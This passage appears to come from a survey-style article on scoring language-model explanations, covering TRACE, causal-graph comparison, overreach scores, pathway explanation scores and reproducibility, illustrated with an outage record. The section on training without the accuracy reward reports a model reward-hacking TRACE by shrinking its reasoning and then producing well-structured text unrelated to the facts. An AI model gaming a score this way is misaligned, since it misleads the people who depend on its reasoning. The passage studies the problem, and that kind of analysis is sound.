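Now replace "payment" with "delivery" in the first sentence. The delivery service's certificate had not expired, so the conclusion is false. But the first sentence still states a fact in support of the claim, and the other four haven't changed at all. If the labels stay the same, so does the score. Small changes of tone, on the other hand, make a large difference:

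| Version | Conclusion | V | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| "Delivery" instead of "payment" | False | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| The false version without "probably" | False | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| The same, also without sentence 4 | False | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The false argument scores highest when it expresses no doubt and includes no check. The evidence doesn't have to be relevant to the claim. For example, if "Release 41 changed the wording of a help page, so the certificate expired" were split into two sentences, they would count as data and a claim, with a good transition between them.

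### TRACE and accuracy

Kim and Yang tested TRACE on 26,320 chains of thought from seven models answering questions from 39 benchmarks. All seven models date from 2025 and have newer successors. Across the 273 combinations of model and benchmark, the average TRACE score had a correlation of 0.74 with the share of correct answers, compared with −0.15 for the length of the reasoning and −0.21 for the variety of its vocabulary. For individual models, the correlation between TRACE score and accuracy across benchmarks ranged from 0.78 to 0.91.

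The 0.74 is probably somewhat too high. Kim and Yang decided which transitions count as good or bad by trying many combinations and keeping the one that correlated best with benchmark accuracy. They don't mention setting aside any benchmarks to test the final version.

The correlations within models may largely reflect how hard the benchmarks are. On a hard question, a model is likely to hedge and recheck more, which lowers its score, and it is also more likely to be wrong. GPT-OSS 120B had 99% accuracy and an average score of 0.773 on college physics, compared with 41% and 0.497 on graduate-level literature and arts. Scores could follow difficulty without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones on the same question.

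Right answers scored only slightly higher than wrong ones on average. Kim and Yang grouped the benchmarks into six subject areas, and the difference ranged from 0.038 in business, economics and law to 0.071 in the natural sciences. A model's style can affect the score more than correctness does. GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen Turbo both got 99% of grade-school mathematics problems right, but their average scores were 0.751 and 0.620.

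When the task is the same for every model, the ranking by score can differ widely from the ranking by accuracy. These are the results on AIME, a US mathematics competition, averaged over two years of problems:

| Model | Accuracy | TRACE score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 92% | 0.581 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 85% | 0.628 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 82% | 0.641 |
| Qwen Flash | 72% | 0.583 |
| Qwen Turbo | 67% | 0.559 |
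| GPT-OSS 20B | 65% | 0.623 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 32% | 0.582 |

DeepSeek R1 answered nearly three times as many problems correctly as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the two models' structure scores are practically identical. Across all seven models, the correlation between correct answers and structure scores is about 0.3, although seven models are too few for a reliable estimate.

Kim and Yang also checked TRACE against a model judge, GPT-4.1, which compared answers from DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B and chose a winner for each request. The winner had the higher TRACE score in 64% of mathematics comparisons, 56% of coding comparisons and 50% of creative writing comparisons, where chance agreement is 50%. Choosing the answer with the more varied vocabulary matched the judge in 59% of mathematics comparisons and 53% of creative writing comparisons. Kim and Yang attribute TRACE's modest agreement with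 the judge partly to its lack of fact-checking and partly to its classifier's poor handling of code and narrative text, and they recommend caution in using it on such material.

### TRACE as a training reward

The strongest evidence in TRACE's favour is a training experiment. In reinforcement learning, a model generates several answers to a problem, a program gives each answer a reward, and training makes answers like the highly rewarded ones more likely. Kim and Yang trained a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on the grade-school problems of GSM8K with this reward:

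reward = 2 × correct + TRACE + length

"Correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. "Length" rises from 0 towards 1 as the reasoning gets longer. A second run left out TRACE but kept the other two terms, so that any difference between the runs would not simply come from longer reasoning.

| Training | GSM8K accuracy | ARC-Challenge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.75% | 55.80% |
| Correct + length | 77.86% | 57.93% |
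| Correct + length + TRACE | 84.69% | 59.90% |

Adding TRACE raised accuracy on new GSM8K problems by 6.8 points. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions that the training didn't cover, it added 2.0 points, which is small enough to be chance. TRACE and length together always contribute less than 2 to the reward, so a right answer always earned more than a wrong one. TRACE could only change which answers training favoured among those equally right or equally wrong, but this was apparently enough to improve accuracy on GSM8K.

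The gain shows that TRACE can be useful, but not that it measures sound reasoning. *Spurious Rewards* trained a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with random rewards, and its accuracy on a standard test rose by 21.4 points. Rewards based on the right answers raised it by 29.1 points. The paper's explanation is that the training method can strengthen habits a model already has, even when the reward contains no information. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) summarises other experiments in which models from the same family improved when rewarded for format alone.

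The model in the TRACE experiment is also derived from Qwen. Kim and Yang's second run shows that rewarding correctness and length didn't produce the whole gain on its own. A third run with a random number in place of TRACE would show whether the labels mattered. Kim and Yang report only one result for each reward, and repeated runs of the same training can end at different accuracies.

Rephrasing would be another useful test of TRACE, though nobody appears to have tried it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. One of these studies trained a model with rewards from a process reward model, which scores individual reasoning steps. When the researchers rephrased the trained model's responses, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared, which means much of the gain came from wording.

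### What happened without the accuracy reward

In preliminary experiments with TRACE as the only reward, Kim and Yang saw the model exploit the score, a problem known as reward hacking. Its reasoning shrank to a single claim with minimal evidence and no hedging. Under the formula, a claim followed by one sentence of backing scores a perfect 1.0, because both sentences are allowed and the only transition is good.

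Adding the length reward stopped the shrinking, but the model then produced well-structured reasoning unrelated to the facts. Only the reward for right answers fixed this. That reward requires a reference answer, so TRACE's success in training doesn't extend to tasks where nobody knows the right answer, which is where a score without a reference would be most useful.

Kim and Yang state that TRACE evaluates structure and not factual correctness, but they also conclude that logically sound reasoning leads to better answers. Their employer, the Korea Institute of Science and Technology Information, went further in its announcement (KISTI (2026)) by presenting TRACE as assessing AI "cognitive processes", although the program has access only to the text a model writes.

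### A wrong answer with 0.86 and a right one with 0.42

One of the paper's case studies is a chemistry question that asks whether oxygen is a weaker or stronger oxidant in basic solutions, and whether it reacts faster or slower in acidic ones. The correct answers are "weaker" and "slower". Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered "weaker" and "faster", the second based on the false assumption that the hydrogen ions in acid speed up the reaction. Its response included a double-check, which went over the correct half again but repeated the false assumption in the other. Kim and Yang marked seven of the response's fifteen sentences as invalid, but all seven have the maximum state validity of 1, and the final score was 0.86.

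In the opposite case, GPT-OSS 20B correctly diagnosed a young man who had been withdrawn for six weeks and believed aliens were sending him messages through the television. He had schizophreniform disorder, which has the symptoms of schizophrenia but lasts between one and six months. The model's reasoning scored 0.42, and Kim and Yang describe it as a lucky guess with hesitation.

That description seems unfair. The model ruled out a brief psychosis because the case mentioned no acute stress, and it ruled out schizophrenia because six weeks was too short. Kim and Yang's own table marks both sentences as valid, but both have a state validity of 0 because the classifier labelled one a rebuttal and the other a rebuttal with a qualifier. Ruling out alternatives is ordinary in both medical and software diagnosis. If the outage record had included the question "Could a certificate have expired instead?",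 it could have led an engineer to the true cause, but it would probably have scored 0 under TRACE.

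## Causal structure: whether a complete account is a true one

TRACE labels the role of each sentence and ignores what the sentence asserts. An explanation of an outage asserts that some events caused others, and a program or a person can turn these assertions into a causal graph. Each event becomes a node, and each claim that one event caused another becomes an arrow. The outage record has four nodes and three arrows:

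release 41 → memory runs out → servers restart → requests time out

This is the record's stated causal structure. The engineers eventually established a different one:

certificate expires → connection fails → requests time out → servers restart

The last arrow stands for the health check that restarted the unresponsive servers. Both graphs contain the restarts and the timeouts, but in opposite order.

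The record is easy to convert into a graph because its mechanism field lists the events in sequence, but ordinary prose is harder. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) audited 50 reasoning texts and found conversion errors in 22. The most common problem, in 14 texts, was a causal link that the model relied on without naming the events or the direction. In six texts, the converter added an arrow that didn't belong. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) reports better results for its own converter, with over 98% of nodes and over 93% of causal relations passing its checks. The converter's mistakes carry over into any score that a program computes from the graph.

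### Three meanings of "complete"

People call a causal account complete in at least three senses.

| Meaning | What a checker needs | The outage record |
|---|---|---|
| Every required field has content | The text and the required format | Complete |
| The chain from the stated cause to the effect has no gap | The text | Complete |
| The account includes every real cause | The text and a reference | Incomplete |

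A validator can check the first. For the second, a program can follow the arrows from the stated cause to see whether they lead to the effect.

Some systems produce gap-free chains by design. Lan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Causal-Audit*, answer questions about whether a change would make some outcome more or less likely. A language model proposes effects of the change, then effects of those effects, until a chain reaches the outcome. If the search only gets close, the model judges whether a direct link to the outcome is plausible, and if so, the system adds the missing arrow. The model also rates each arrow from 0 to 1 by estimating whether the effect would change without the cause. The score of a chain is the product of these ratings, provided that no event in it contradicts the question:

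chain score = rating of arrow 1 × rating of arrow 2 × …

If each of its three arrows were rated 0.9, the outage record would score 0.73. Adding a true intermediate step, also rated 0.9, would lower the score to 0.66, so the formula penalises detail. The system gives less weight to chains with added arrows, but every rating still comes from the model's general knowledge. Lan and colleagues test the method by the accuracy of its answers, which doesn't show whether the individual arrows are right.

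A map of the real system is a stronger check, but an account can follow a possible route on the map and still reach the wrong diagnosis. In the results of Riddell and colleagues, possible routes were far more common than right diagnoses. In two of their three set-ups, the model could use a tool that listed every path between two components, so once it suspected a component, it could look up a route.

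Only the third kind of completeness concerns what really happened, and measuring it requires a reference. An account is complete only relative to that reference's level of detail. The certificate expired because nobody renewed it, and presumably there was a reason for that too, so whoever writes the reference has to decide where to stop. The number of events in an explanation is a poor substitute for a reference. In *The Illusion of What If*, answers from GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro tended to produce larger graphs than those from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Gemini's longest chains were about as long.

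### Comparing a stated graph with a reference

Two common measures count the arrows that the stated graph shares with the reference graph. An arrow counts as correct only if it connects the same events in the same direction in both graphs.

precision = correct stated arrows / all stated arrows

recall = correct stated arrows / all arrows in the reference

A third measure is structural Hamming distance, which *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Causal Discovery in Cerebral Palsy* (2026) defines as the smallest number of arrow additions, deletions and reversals that would turn one graph into the other. A reversal counts as one change, and a lower distance is better.

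To correct the outage record, an engineer would make five changes: delete the arrows from release 41 to memory and from memory to the restarts, reverse the arrow between restarts and timeouts, and add two arrows to connect the certificate to the timeouts. The table compares the record with three other possible explanations.

| Explanation | Precision | Recall | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outage record | 0/3 | 0/3 | 5 |
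| The true chain, but without the restarts | 2/2 | 2/3 | 1 |
| The whole true chain, plus release 41 exhausting memory and so causing restarts | 3/5 | 3/3 | 2 |
| No causal claims at all | Undefined | 0/3 | 3 |

The third explanation has perfect recall even though it names release 41 as a cause as well as the certificate. Recall alone would therefore reward a model for listing every possible cause. The distance penalises false arrows, and by this measure the outage record scores worse than no explanation.

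All three measures depend on how the reference divides events into nodes. If the engineers had drawn the health check as a separate node, the reference would have four arrows, and the same record's distance would rise from 5 to 7. Someone also has to decide whether differently worded events, such as "requests time out" and "checkout stops responding", count as the same node.

Jeong, Vishnubhatla and colleagues (2026) avoided the wording problem in *Large Language Models for Causal Relations Extraction in Social Media* by giving models a fixed list of events. The models read social media posts about Hurricanes Irma and Harvey and listed causes and effects. To build the reference for each hurricane, the researchers took a general graph of storm impacts and kept only the arrows that official reports on that hurricane supported. On Irma, GPT-5.5 averaged 64% precision, 45% recall and a distance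 of 9.6 over ten runs.

They then repeated the test with posts that contained no relevant information. GPT-5.5's recall on Irma fell to 28%, but its precision rose to 100%, and its distance improved to 8.6. The model stated fewer arrows, and all of them matched the reference, presumably because it already knew what hurricanes do. A stated graph can therefore be close to the reference even when the evidence doesn't support it. That closeness also doesn't show whether the stated causes drove the model's own answer. The reference has gaps too, so a real cause that the official reports never mention counts as a mistake by the model.

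### Why a gap-free chain can point the wrong way

If nobody has a reference, data about the events can't always replace it, because data can fit a causal chain equally well in both directions. In one account, connection failures (A) cause timeouts (B), which cause restarts (C). In the reverse account (C → B → A), restarts cause timeouts, which cause connection failures, perhaps because customers' retries overload the network.

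Suppose the shop has records for 1,000 hours. Timeouts occurred in 100 of them, and the other 900 had no problems at all.

| Hours with timeouts | Restarts | No restarts |
|---|---|---|
| Connection failures | 40 | 40 |
| No connection failures | 10 | 10 |

Connection failures and restarts are correlated, since both occur only in hours with timeouts. But within those hours, restarts occurred half the time whether or not there were connection failures. So once an engineer knows that an hour had timeouts, knowing whether it also had connection failures doesn't help predict restarts. In statistical terms, A and C are conditionally independent given B, as both chains predict.

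The proof takes a few lines. In a causal graph, the probability of a combination of events is the product of each event's probability given its direct causes, a standard rule that Haghighat and Janzing (2026), in *Formalizing and Falsifying Causal Pathways of Rare Events*, also start from. Writing P(B|A) for the probability of B given A, the two chains give:

A → B → C: P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|B)

C → B → A: P(C) × P(B|C) × P(A|B)

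By the definition of conditional probability, both products equal

P(A, B) × P(B, C) / P(B)

So the second chain can fit the data just as well as the first, and more hours of the same records wouldn't show which is right. Graphs that imply the same conditional independences are called Markov equivalent. A graph in which timeouts cause both other events (A ← B → C) is equivalent to both chains. A graph in which both other events cause timeouts (A → B ← C) is not, because it implies that connection failures and restarts are unrelated overall but become related when only hours with timeouts are considered. Data can therefore rule out some graphs, but can't distinguish a chain from its reverse.

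Researchers represent such a group with a graph called a CPDAG, which has arrowheads only where the direction is the same in every member of the group. Models can work with these graphs. In *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (2026), a model wrote a CPDAG and then used it to answer a question. It answered 93.0% of 128 problems correctly, and 96.9% when the researchers supplied correct graphs. Most of the difference came from problems where the model had failed to produce a usable graph. An explanation format that allowed lines without arrowheads would let a model leave a direction unspecified. The outage record's format forces the model to choose one, and either choice would pass as gap-free.

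Information beyond conditional independence can settle the direction of causation. Precise times help, since effects don't precede causes. Interventions help too. If the engineers switch off the automatic restarts and requests still time out, the restarts were not the cause. Unusual events can sometimes also help. *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events* (2026) uses the idea that rare disturbances travel along causal paths and seldom arise on their own. Its statistical test can reject certain kinds of false graph from a single outlier. In the outage, the memory readings stayed normal while the servers restarted, which is hard to reconcile with a disturbance that passed through memory.

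### Whether better explanations lead to working fixes

Fixing a bug is also an intervention. Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, had models explain software failures, scored the explanations, and then tested whether the explanations helped the models write a fix. An explanation gets one point for each of these criteria:

- it is readable at a school grade level of 12 or below;
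- it identifies the problem correctly;
- it gives a clear causal chain from the fault to the failure;
- it recommends concrete next steps;
- it refers to the code at least twice;
- it is brief.

A program checks readability and code references, and a model judge decides the other four. The 12 bugs came from a public collection of Java bugs, which the researchers translated into Python to make models less likely to remember the published fixes. Before the model explained a bug, they showed it information such as the code, the failing test or the error message, in 93 combinations. A fix passed if the test that had revealed the bug now succeeded.

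The table shows the share of fixes that passed in the largest batch, where most explanations drew on three kinds of material.

| Model | No explanation | Lowest-scoring quarter | Highest-scoring quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 30.6% | 35.2% | 57.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 50.0% | 34.1% | 89.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 41.7% | 37.6% | 71.0% |

Higher-scoring explanations were clearly associated with more working fixes, and for two models the lowest-scoring explanations were associated with fewer working fixes than having no explanation. Porbeck and colleagues found that this link was strongest for the criteria on the problem, the causal chain and the next steps, and weaker for readability, brevity and code references. The table groups explanations into quarters by total score, so it doesn't show what a clear causal chain contributes by itself.

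The link may not be causal, however. Each quarter pools explanations of all 12 bugs, and an easy bug is probably both easier to explain and easier to fix. DeepSeek's results with two kinds of material are consistent with this. Overall, 50.0% of its fixes passed both with and without explanations, but the rate with explanations was 36.0% in the lowest quarter and 78.9% in the highest. We would expect this pattern if the explanations had no effect and the score only separated hard bugs from easy ones. GPT-5 mini's results are better evidence that explanations help, since its overall rate in the same batch rose from 30.6% to 47.2%, although the first figure rests on only 36 attempts. Comparing good and bad explanations of the same bug would distinguish between the two possibilities.

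A working fix is still better evidence than a clear chain, because whether it works depends on how the software behaves. But it doesn't prove that the explanation is true. The model also had a description of the bug, so it could have found the fix despite a wrong explanation. And Porbeck and colleagues reran only the one test, so a fix that broke something else would still have passed.

### When a fuller story is a worse one

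Often there is nothing to fix and no reference either. If a student's phone and self-reports show little sleep on Tuesday, nobody may know why. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, therefore measured whether explanations of such days claim more than the data support, which they call epistemic overreach. They use 16 yes-or-no questions in five groups:

overreach score = questions answered yes / 16

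The questions are about personal data, but most also apply to the outage record. The scores in the last column are illustrative and not part of the study.

| Group | What the questions ask about | Outage record |
|---|---|---|
| Causes (3) | Unsupported causes, associations treated as causes, speculative mechanisms | 3 |
| Missing context (3) | Ignoring missing evidence, treating it as normal, assuming unobserved circumstances | 1 |
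| Confidence (3) | Overstated certainty, too little hedging, overly broad conclusions | 2 |
| Timing (4) | Wrong order, wrong time, later events causing earlier ones, impossible cause–effect timing | 0 |
| Diagnosis (3) | Unsupported illnesses, mental states or serious problems | 0 |

The record scores 6/16, or 0.38. It includes a cause inferred from timing and an invented memory problem, omits the fact that its evidence contains no memory readings, and has a stated confidence of 0.9. A record that listed only the restarts and timeouts and left the cause open would be less complete but would have a better score, 0.

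Zhu and colleagues took 829 unusual days from three datasets about US college students. On each day, a student's activity, sleep or mood was well below the student's own recent level. Three models each explained every day using three amounts of evidence and two prompts, which gives 829 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 14,922 explanations. The smallest amount of evidence covered activity, sleep and mood. The next added signals such as phone use, and the largest also included context such as deadlines or location. One prompt asked what might have caused the unusual day. The other told the model to stay within the evidence, mention missing data and express uncertainty. A model judge answered the 16 questions.

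With the simple prompt, the average scores on the three datasets were 0.168, 0.139 and 0.142, or a little over two problems per explanation. Unsupported causes were the most common problem. Models usually described the day correctly and then attributed what happened to stress, tiredness or social withdrawal. On average, explanations had 30 to 39% of the possible causal problems but almost none of the timing problems. The stricter prompt lowered the average scores to 0.098, 0.083 and 0.090.

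More evidence didn't reliably help. The average score stayed at about 0.17 in one dataset however much evidence the models had, and fell in the other two. GPT-5 nano's score in the first dataset even rose slightly, from 0.211 with the least evidence to 0.223 with the most. Zhu and colleagues suggest that details such as deadlines give a model material for a plausible story without showing that the story is true. They also observe that Llama 3.2, which had the lowest scores, stayed closer to the data, while the other two models more often gave fuller accounts. This is weak evidence that fuller accounts cause overreach, since it comes from only three models, all small and now dated. The link is still plausible, because each added cause is another claim that needs support.

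*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) found a related pattern for answers that could be checked. It tested models on 27 datasets in which the task is to find the best explanation for some observations. Within datasets, longer chains of thought were associated with lower accuracy. As with TRACE, harder questions may partly explain this.

The overreach score measures whether an explanation is supported, not whether it is true. The student may really have been stressed. If the logs in the outage example had contained nothing about certificates, a confident record blaming the expired certificate would still have been true but would have scored badly. A low score may just mean that the explanation avoids causal claims, so a system that optimised the score alone would learn not to explain anything. The score is still useful for detecting unsupported explanations.

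### The pathway explanation score

Haghighat and Janzing try to make a causal story precise enough for data to count against it. Their method is for rare events, such as an outage. The author of the story must say which events were root causes, meaning that something unusual happened there, and which followed in the normal way. If the supposedly normal steps are improbable, the story is a poor explanation. The pathway explanation score is

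score = 1 − log P(all other events in the story, if the root causes are made to happen) / log P(the event to be explained)

The score is 1 if the root causes make the rest of the story certain. It is 0 if the rest of the story, given the root causes, is as improbable as the event was to begin with, and negative if it is less probable than that. For a simple chain with one root cause, the probability of the rest of the story given that cause is the product of the probabilities of the steps.

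Haghighat and Janzing asked Claude Opus 4.5 for a story of how an imaginary American became homeless. In its chain, a man develops schizophrenia, loses his jobs, is evicted, has no family to help him, and ends up on the streets. In separate conversations, the model estimated the probabilities of the four steps as 0.55, 0.8, 0.05 and 0.2, and the overall probability of long-term homelessness as 0.0005. The score is

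1 − log(0.55 × 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.2) / log(0.0005) ≈ 0.29

The third step is weak because eviction doesn't explain why the man has no family support. His illness does, since his sibling had cut contact after a psychotic episode. An arrow from the illness to the loss of family support would fix this. The chain had no gap as written, but the score showed which step was unconvincing.

The same calculation works for the outage. Suppose, using invented numbers, that timeouts on this scale occur in one hour out of 1,000, running out of memory leads to restarts 90% of the time, and restarts lead to such timeouts 80% of the time. The result then depends on how often a release exhausts the memory.

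| Story | Probability of the steps | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Release 41, if 0.5% of releases exhaust the memory | 0.005 × 0.9 × 0.8 | 0.19 |
| Release 41, if 50% of releases exhaust the memory | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 | 0.85 |
| Release 41, with the memory problem as a second root cause | 0.9 × 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Expired certificate, failed connection, timeouts | 0.99 × 0.95 | 0.99 |

The false story scores far below the true one in a shop where releases rarely exhaust the memory, but it scores 0.85 in a shop with careless releases, even though it is still false. Declaring the memory problem a root cause raises its score further, because root causes need no explanation. Haghighat and Janzing therefore prefer stories with few root causes.

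A low score doesn't automatically refute a story, because several ordinary steps can each turn out a little unusual. Haghighat and Janzing give a bound for this. If c is the negative natural logarithm of the steps' combined probability, and three events are not root causes, then a true story would look at least this improbable with a probability of at most

e⁻ᶜ × (1 + c + c²/2)

For the first row of the table, c is 5.63 and the bound is 0.08. At the usual threshold of 0.05, we would not reject the explanation that release 41 caused the outage, despite its score of 0.19.

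The method needs a causal graph, a choice of root causes, and probabilities from normal operation. The bound also assumes that a larger disturbance in a cause never makes a large disturbance in its effect less likely. Haghighat and Janzing warn that a high score doesn't verify the graph or the probabilities. When the probabilities come from the same model as the story, as in the homelessness example, the score tests only whether the model's claims are consistent with each other. Testing the story against the world requires records of how often each step normally follows the one before, and a company may not have those records for a failure it has never seen.

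## Reproducibility: getting the same explanation twice

A company that has neither such records nor a reference can still run the model again. If ten runs all give release 41 as the cause, the diagnosis looks more credible than if they give ten different causes. Reproducibility is one of the easiest properties of an explanation to measure, because rerunning a model requires neither an expert nor a known right answer.

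### Four kinds of repetition

People use the word "reproducible" for at least four things, which differ in what someone repeats and what stays fixed.

| Kind | What someone repeats | What stays fixed | Outage example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regeneration | The model's run | The request | Ten runs all blame release 41 |
| Paraphrase | The model's run, with new wording | The meaning of the request | The model blames release 41 whether the engineers write "outage" or "downtime" |
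| Rescoring | The scorer's run | The explanation | A model judge gives the record 4 out of 5 both times |
| Replay | A fixed calculation | A stored record | A program recomputes the record's score from its saved fields |

An explanation that stays the same when regenerated from the same prompt may still change when the prompt is paraphrased. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that models can react to spacing, capital letters and punctuation, and that removing a comma can change an answer. They also note that explanations vary between identical runs. A difference between the explanations for two paraphrases may therefore have nothing to do with the wording, so a fair test needs repeated runs of each version.

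### A score that replays exactly

Choi (2026), in *MARS*, describes a system that shows how far replay can be from regeneration. MARS decides whether a computer program is malicious. A language model examines evidence about the program, such as the functions it can call, and lists claims about its behaviour. Each claim has a category and a severity from 1 to 5. A fixed formula outside the model then adds them up:

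score = Σ (category weight × severity multiplier)

The multipliers for severities 1 to 5 are 0.55, 0.75, 1, 1.25 and 1.5. Suspicious function calls have a weight of 2.2, and signs of network use have a weight of 1. For one of the models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a program scoring below 2.575 counts as benign, one scoring 5.15 or more counts as malicious, and one in between counts as suspicious.

Suppose the model outputs two claims, suspicious function calls with severity 3 and network use with severity 2. The score is 2.2 × 1 + 1 × 0.75 = 2.95, so the program is classified as suspicious. In a second run, the model outputs the same claims but rates the function calls 2. The score falls to 2.2 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.75 = 2.40, and the program is classified as benign.

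Choi recomputed the scores of 9,456 stored sets of claims and got the recorded label every time, even for 2,366 sets from two models that their provider had since withdrawn. Choi also ran the whole procedure ten times on 59 programs with three models. All ten runs gave the same label for only 61 to 69% of the programs, depending on the model. When the same models chose the label directly, without claims or a formula, all ten runs agreed for 69 to 78% of the programs. Direct labels were also more accurate for all six models in the main test, by 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points.

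Replay lets an auditor see which claims produced a label, and it lets the company change the formula and rescore old cases without running the model again. But an exact replay doesn't show that the claims are true, because the same arithmetic on the same claims always gives the same label.

### Jaccard overlap

Comparing whole explanations takes a measure of partial agreement. The most common one for sets of named items is Jaccard overlap, which TRACE also uses to compare labels:

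overlap = items in both sets / items in either set

Suppose the engineers run the model on the outage three times and list the events that each explanation names.

- Run 1: release 41, memory runs out, servers restart, requests time out
- Run 2: release 41, database overloads, servers restart, requests time out
- Run 3: the same four events as run 1

Runs 1 and 2 contain five distinct events in total and share three of them, so their overlap is 3/5 = 0.6. Runs 2 and 3 also have an overlap of 0.6, and runs 1 and 3 have an overlap of 1. The average over the three pairs is 0.73.

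The overlap depends on how events are named. If run 3 had "checkout times out" where run 1 has "requests time out", a program comparing the names would count two different events, and the overlap between the runs would fall from 1 to 0.6. The measure also ignores causal direction. An explanation in which the restarts cause the timeouts has an overlap of 1 with one in which the timeouts cause the restarts, because both contain the same events. Comparing the arrows instead of the events would reveal the difference.

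### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same text

Language models normally pick each token at random according to its probability. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the software always picks the most probable token. Even at zero, most commercial services don't return the same text every time for the same prompt.

The reason lies in how computers add. They store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order of the additions can change the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives this example:

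(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, rounding removes the 0.1 because it is tiny compared with 10²⁰. The lab also added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

The order changes because a server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and its software divides up the additions differently for batches of different sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so one user's result depends on how many other people are sending requests at the same moment. Many engineers assume instead that the order changes because parallel processors finish at unpredictable times. The lab disagrees, because it repeated the same large multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and the results were identical to the last digit.

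Most of these differences are too small to matter. But if "release" and "certificate" are almost equally probable as the next word in the cause field, a rounding difference can change which one is more probable. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that all the text after that point can diverge. Fixing the seed, the number from which software generates its random choices, doesn't prevent this. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls the sampling but not the rounding.

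A server can avoid the problem by adding numbers in the same order for every batch size. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), widely used server software has begun to offer this option, although a different type of processor or number format can still change the output.

Identical output at temperature zero is also weak evidence that the model is confident. If the model gives release 41 a probability of 0.51 and the certificate 0.49, it returns release 41 every time at temperature zero. Sampling at a higher temperature would reveal the near-tie.

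### Sarkar's audit

Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, measured how much outputs changed when they were regenerated, then checked whether the stable ones were correct. The task was to read a prompt (the instructions written for a language model) and list and name its parts, such as rules and conditions. Like causal graphs, these lists consist of named items that a program can compare, although they aren't explanations.

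The main test used 22 prompts and eight models with 8 to 675 billion parameters. Each model received the same prompt two to five times. The prompts already had labels on many of their parts, and the models only had to copy these labels and add any unlabelled parts they found. In the 293 outputs that Sarkar stored, the models marked between 64 and 100% of the listed parts as copied.

The labels also served as the reference for recall and precision in the table. Recall is the share of labelled parts that a model listed. Precision is the share of parts marked as copied that had a label in the prompt. "Rank kept" is explained below.

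| Model | Prompts | Average overlap | Prompts with identical lists | Rank kept | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.1 | 3 | 0.96 | 2 | 68% | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 22 | 0.94 | 15 | 68% | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 19 | 0.80 | 3 | 48% | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 19 | 0.77 | 6 | 27% | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 20 | 0.76 | 4 | 47% | – | – |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6 | 0.70 | 2 | 48% | 1.00 | 0.89 |
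| Qwen3 Coder Next | 20 | 0.58 | 0 | 86% | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 18 | 0.39 | 3 | 99% | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The average overlap ranged from 0.39 to 0.96. Although the task consisted mostly of copying, the runs did not all return the same set of names in 72% of the 127 combinations of model and prompt.

When models had to find the structure themselves, their runs agreed much less. Sarkar gave 11 models 19 real prompts without labels, and the average overlap was 0.22. In 15% of the combinations, the runs had no name in common. Ignoring prefixes and punctuation raised the average only to 0.25, so those differences explain little of the disagreement, though synonyms could explain more. The two tests used different prompts and mostly different models, so the missing labels may not be the only reason for the drop. Still, diagnosing an outage is closer to the second test, because nobody labels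 the causes in a log.

### Stable lists and correct lists

Mistral Large 3 had a higher overlap than the much smaller Ministral 3 8B (0.80 against 0.77) but lower recall (0.84 against 0.94) and lower precision. Someone who chose between them by reproducibility would get the less accurate model. But the gap in overlap may be due to chance. On the 18 prompts that both models completed, it was not statistically significant (p = 0.37), and Ministral returned identical lists for more prompts.

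A model that left out the same rule in every run would have perfect overlap between runs but imperfect recall. On average across runs, 18% of the parts that a model marked as copied did not match any label in the prompt.

Across the seven models with stored outputs, stability and correctness nevertheless went together:

| Measure of correctness | Correlation with overlap, seven models | Without GPT-OSS 120B |
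|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.76 (p = 0.046) | 0.28 (p = 0.594) |
| Precision, all listed parts | 0.69 (p = 0.085) | 0.58 (p = 0.229) |
| Precision, parts marked as copied | 0.90 (p = 0.005) | 0.77 (p = 0.072) |
| F1, all listed parts | 0.76 (p = 0.045) | 0.53 (p = 0.276) |

GPT-OSS 120B was by far the least stable and the least correct, and a single outlier like this can produce a high correlation by itself. Without that model, none of the four correlations is significant. Sarkar concludes that a ranking by reproducibility can't replace a ranking by accuracy. That is right, but seven models are too few to show whether reproducibility and accuracy are related. With six models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the usual level, so 0.77 could well reflect a real link.

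### How firm the ranking is

Sarkar also tested the ranking by drawing prompts at random from the original set, with some repeated and others left out, and ranking the models again. The column "rank kept" gives the share of about 9,600 such draws in which a model stayed in the same place. GPT-OSS 120B came last in 99% of them, but the four models in the middle kept their places in only 27 to 48%. The top two each kept their places in 68%, and MiniMax M2.1 ranks first only because of three prompts. The audit can therefore identify the least reproducible model but not the most reproducible one.

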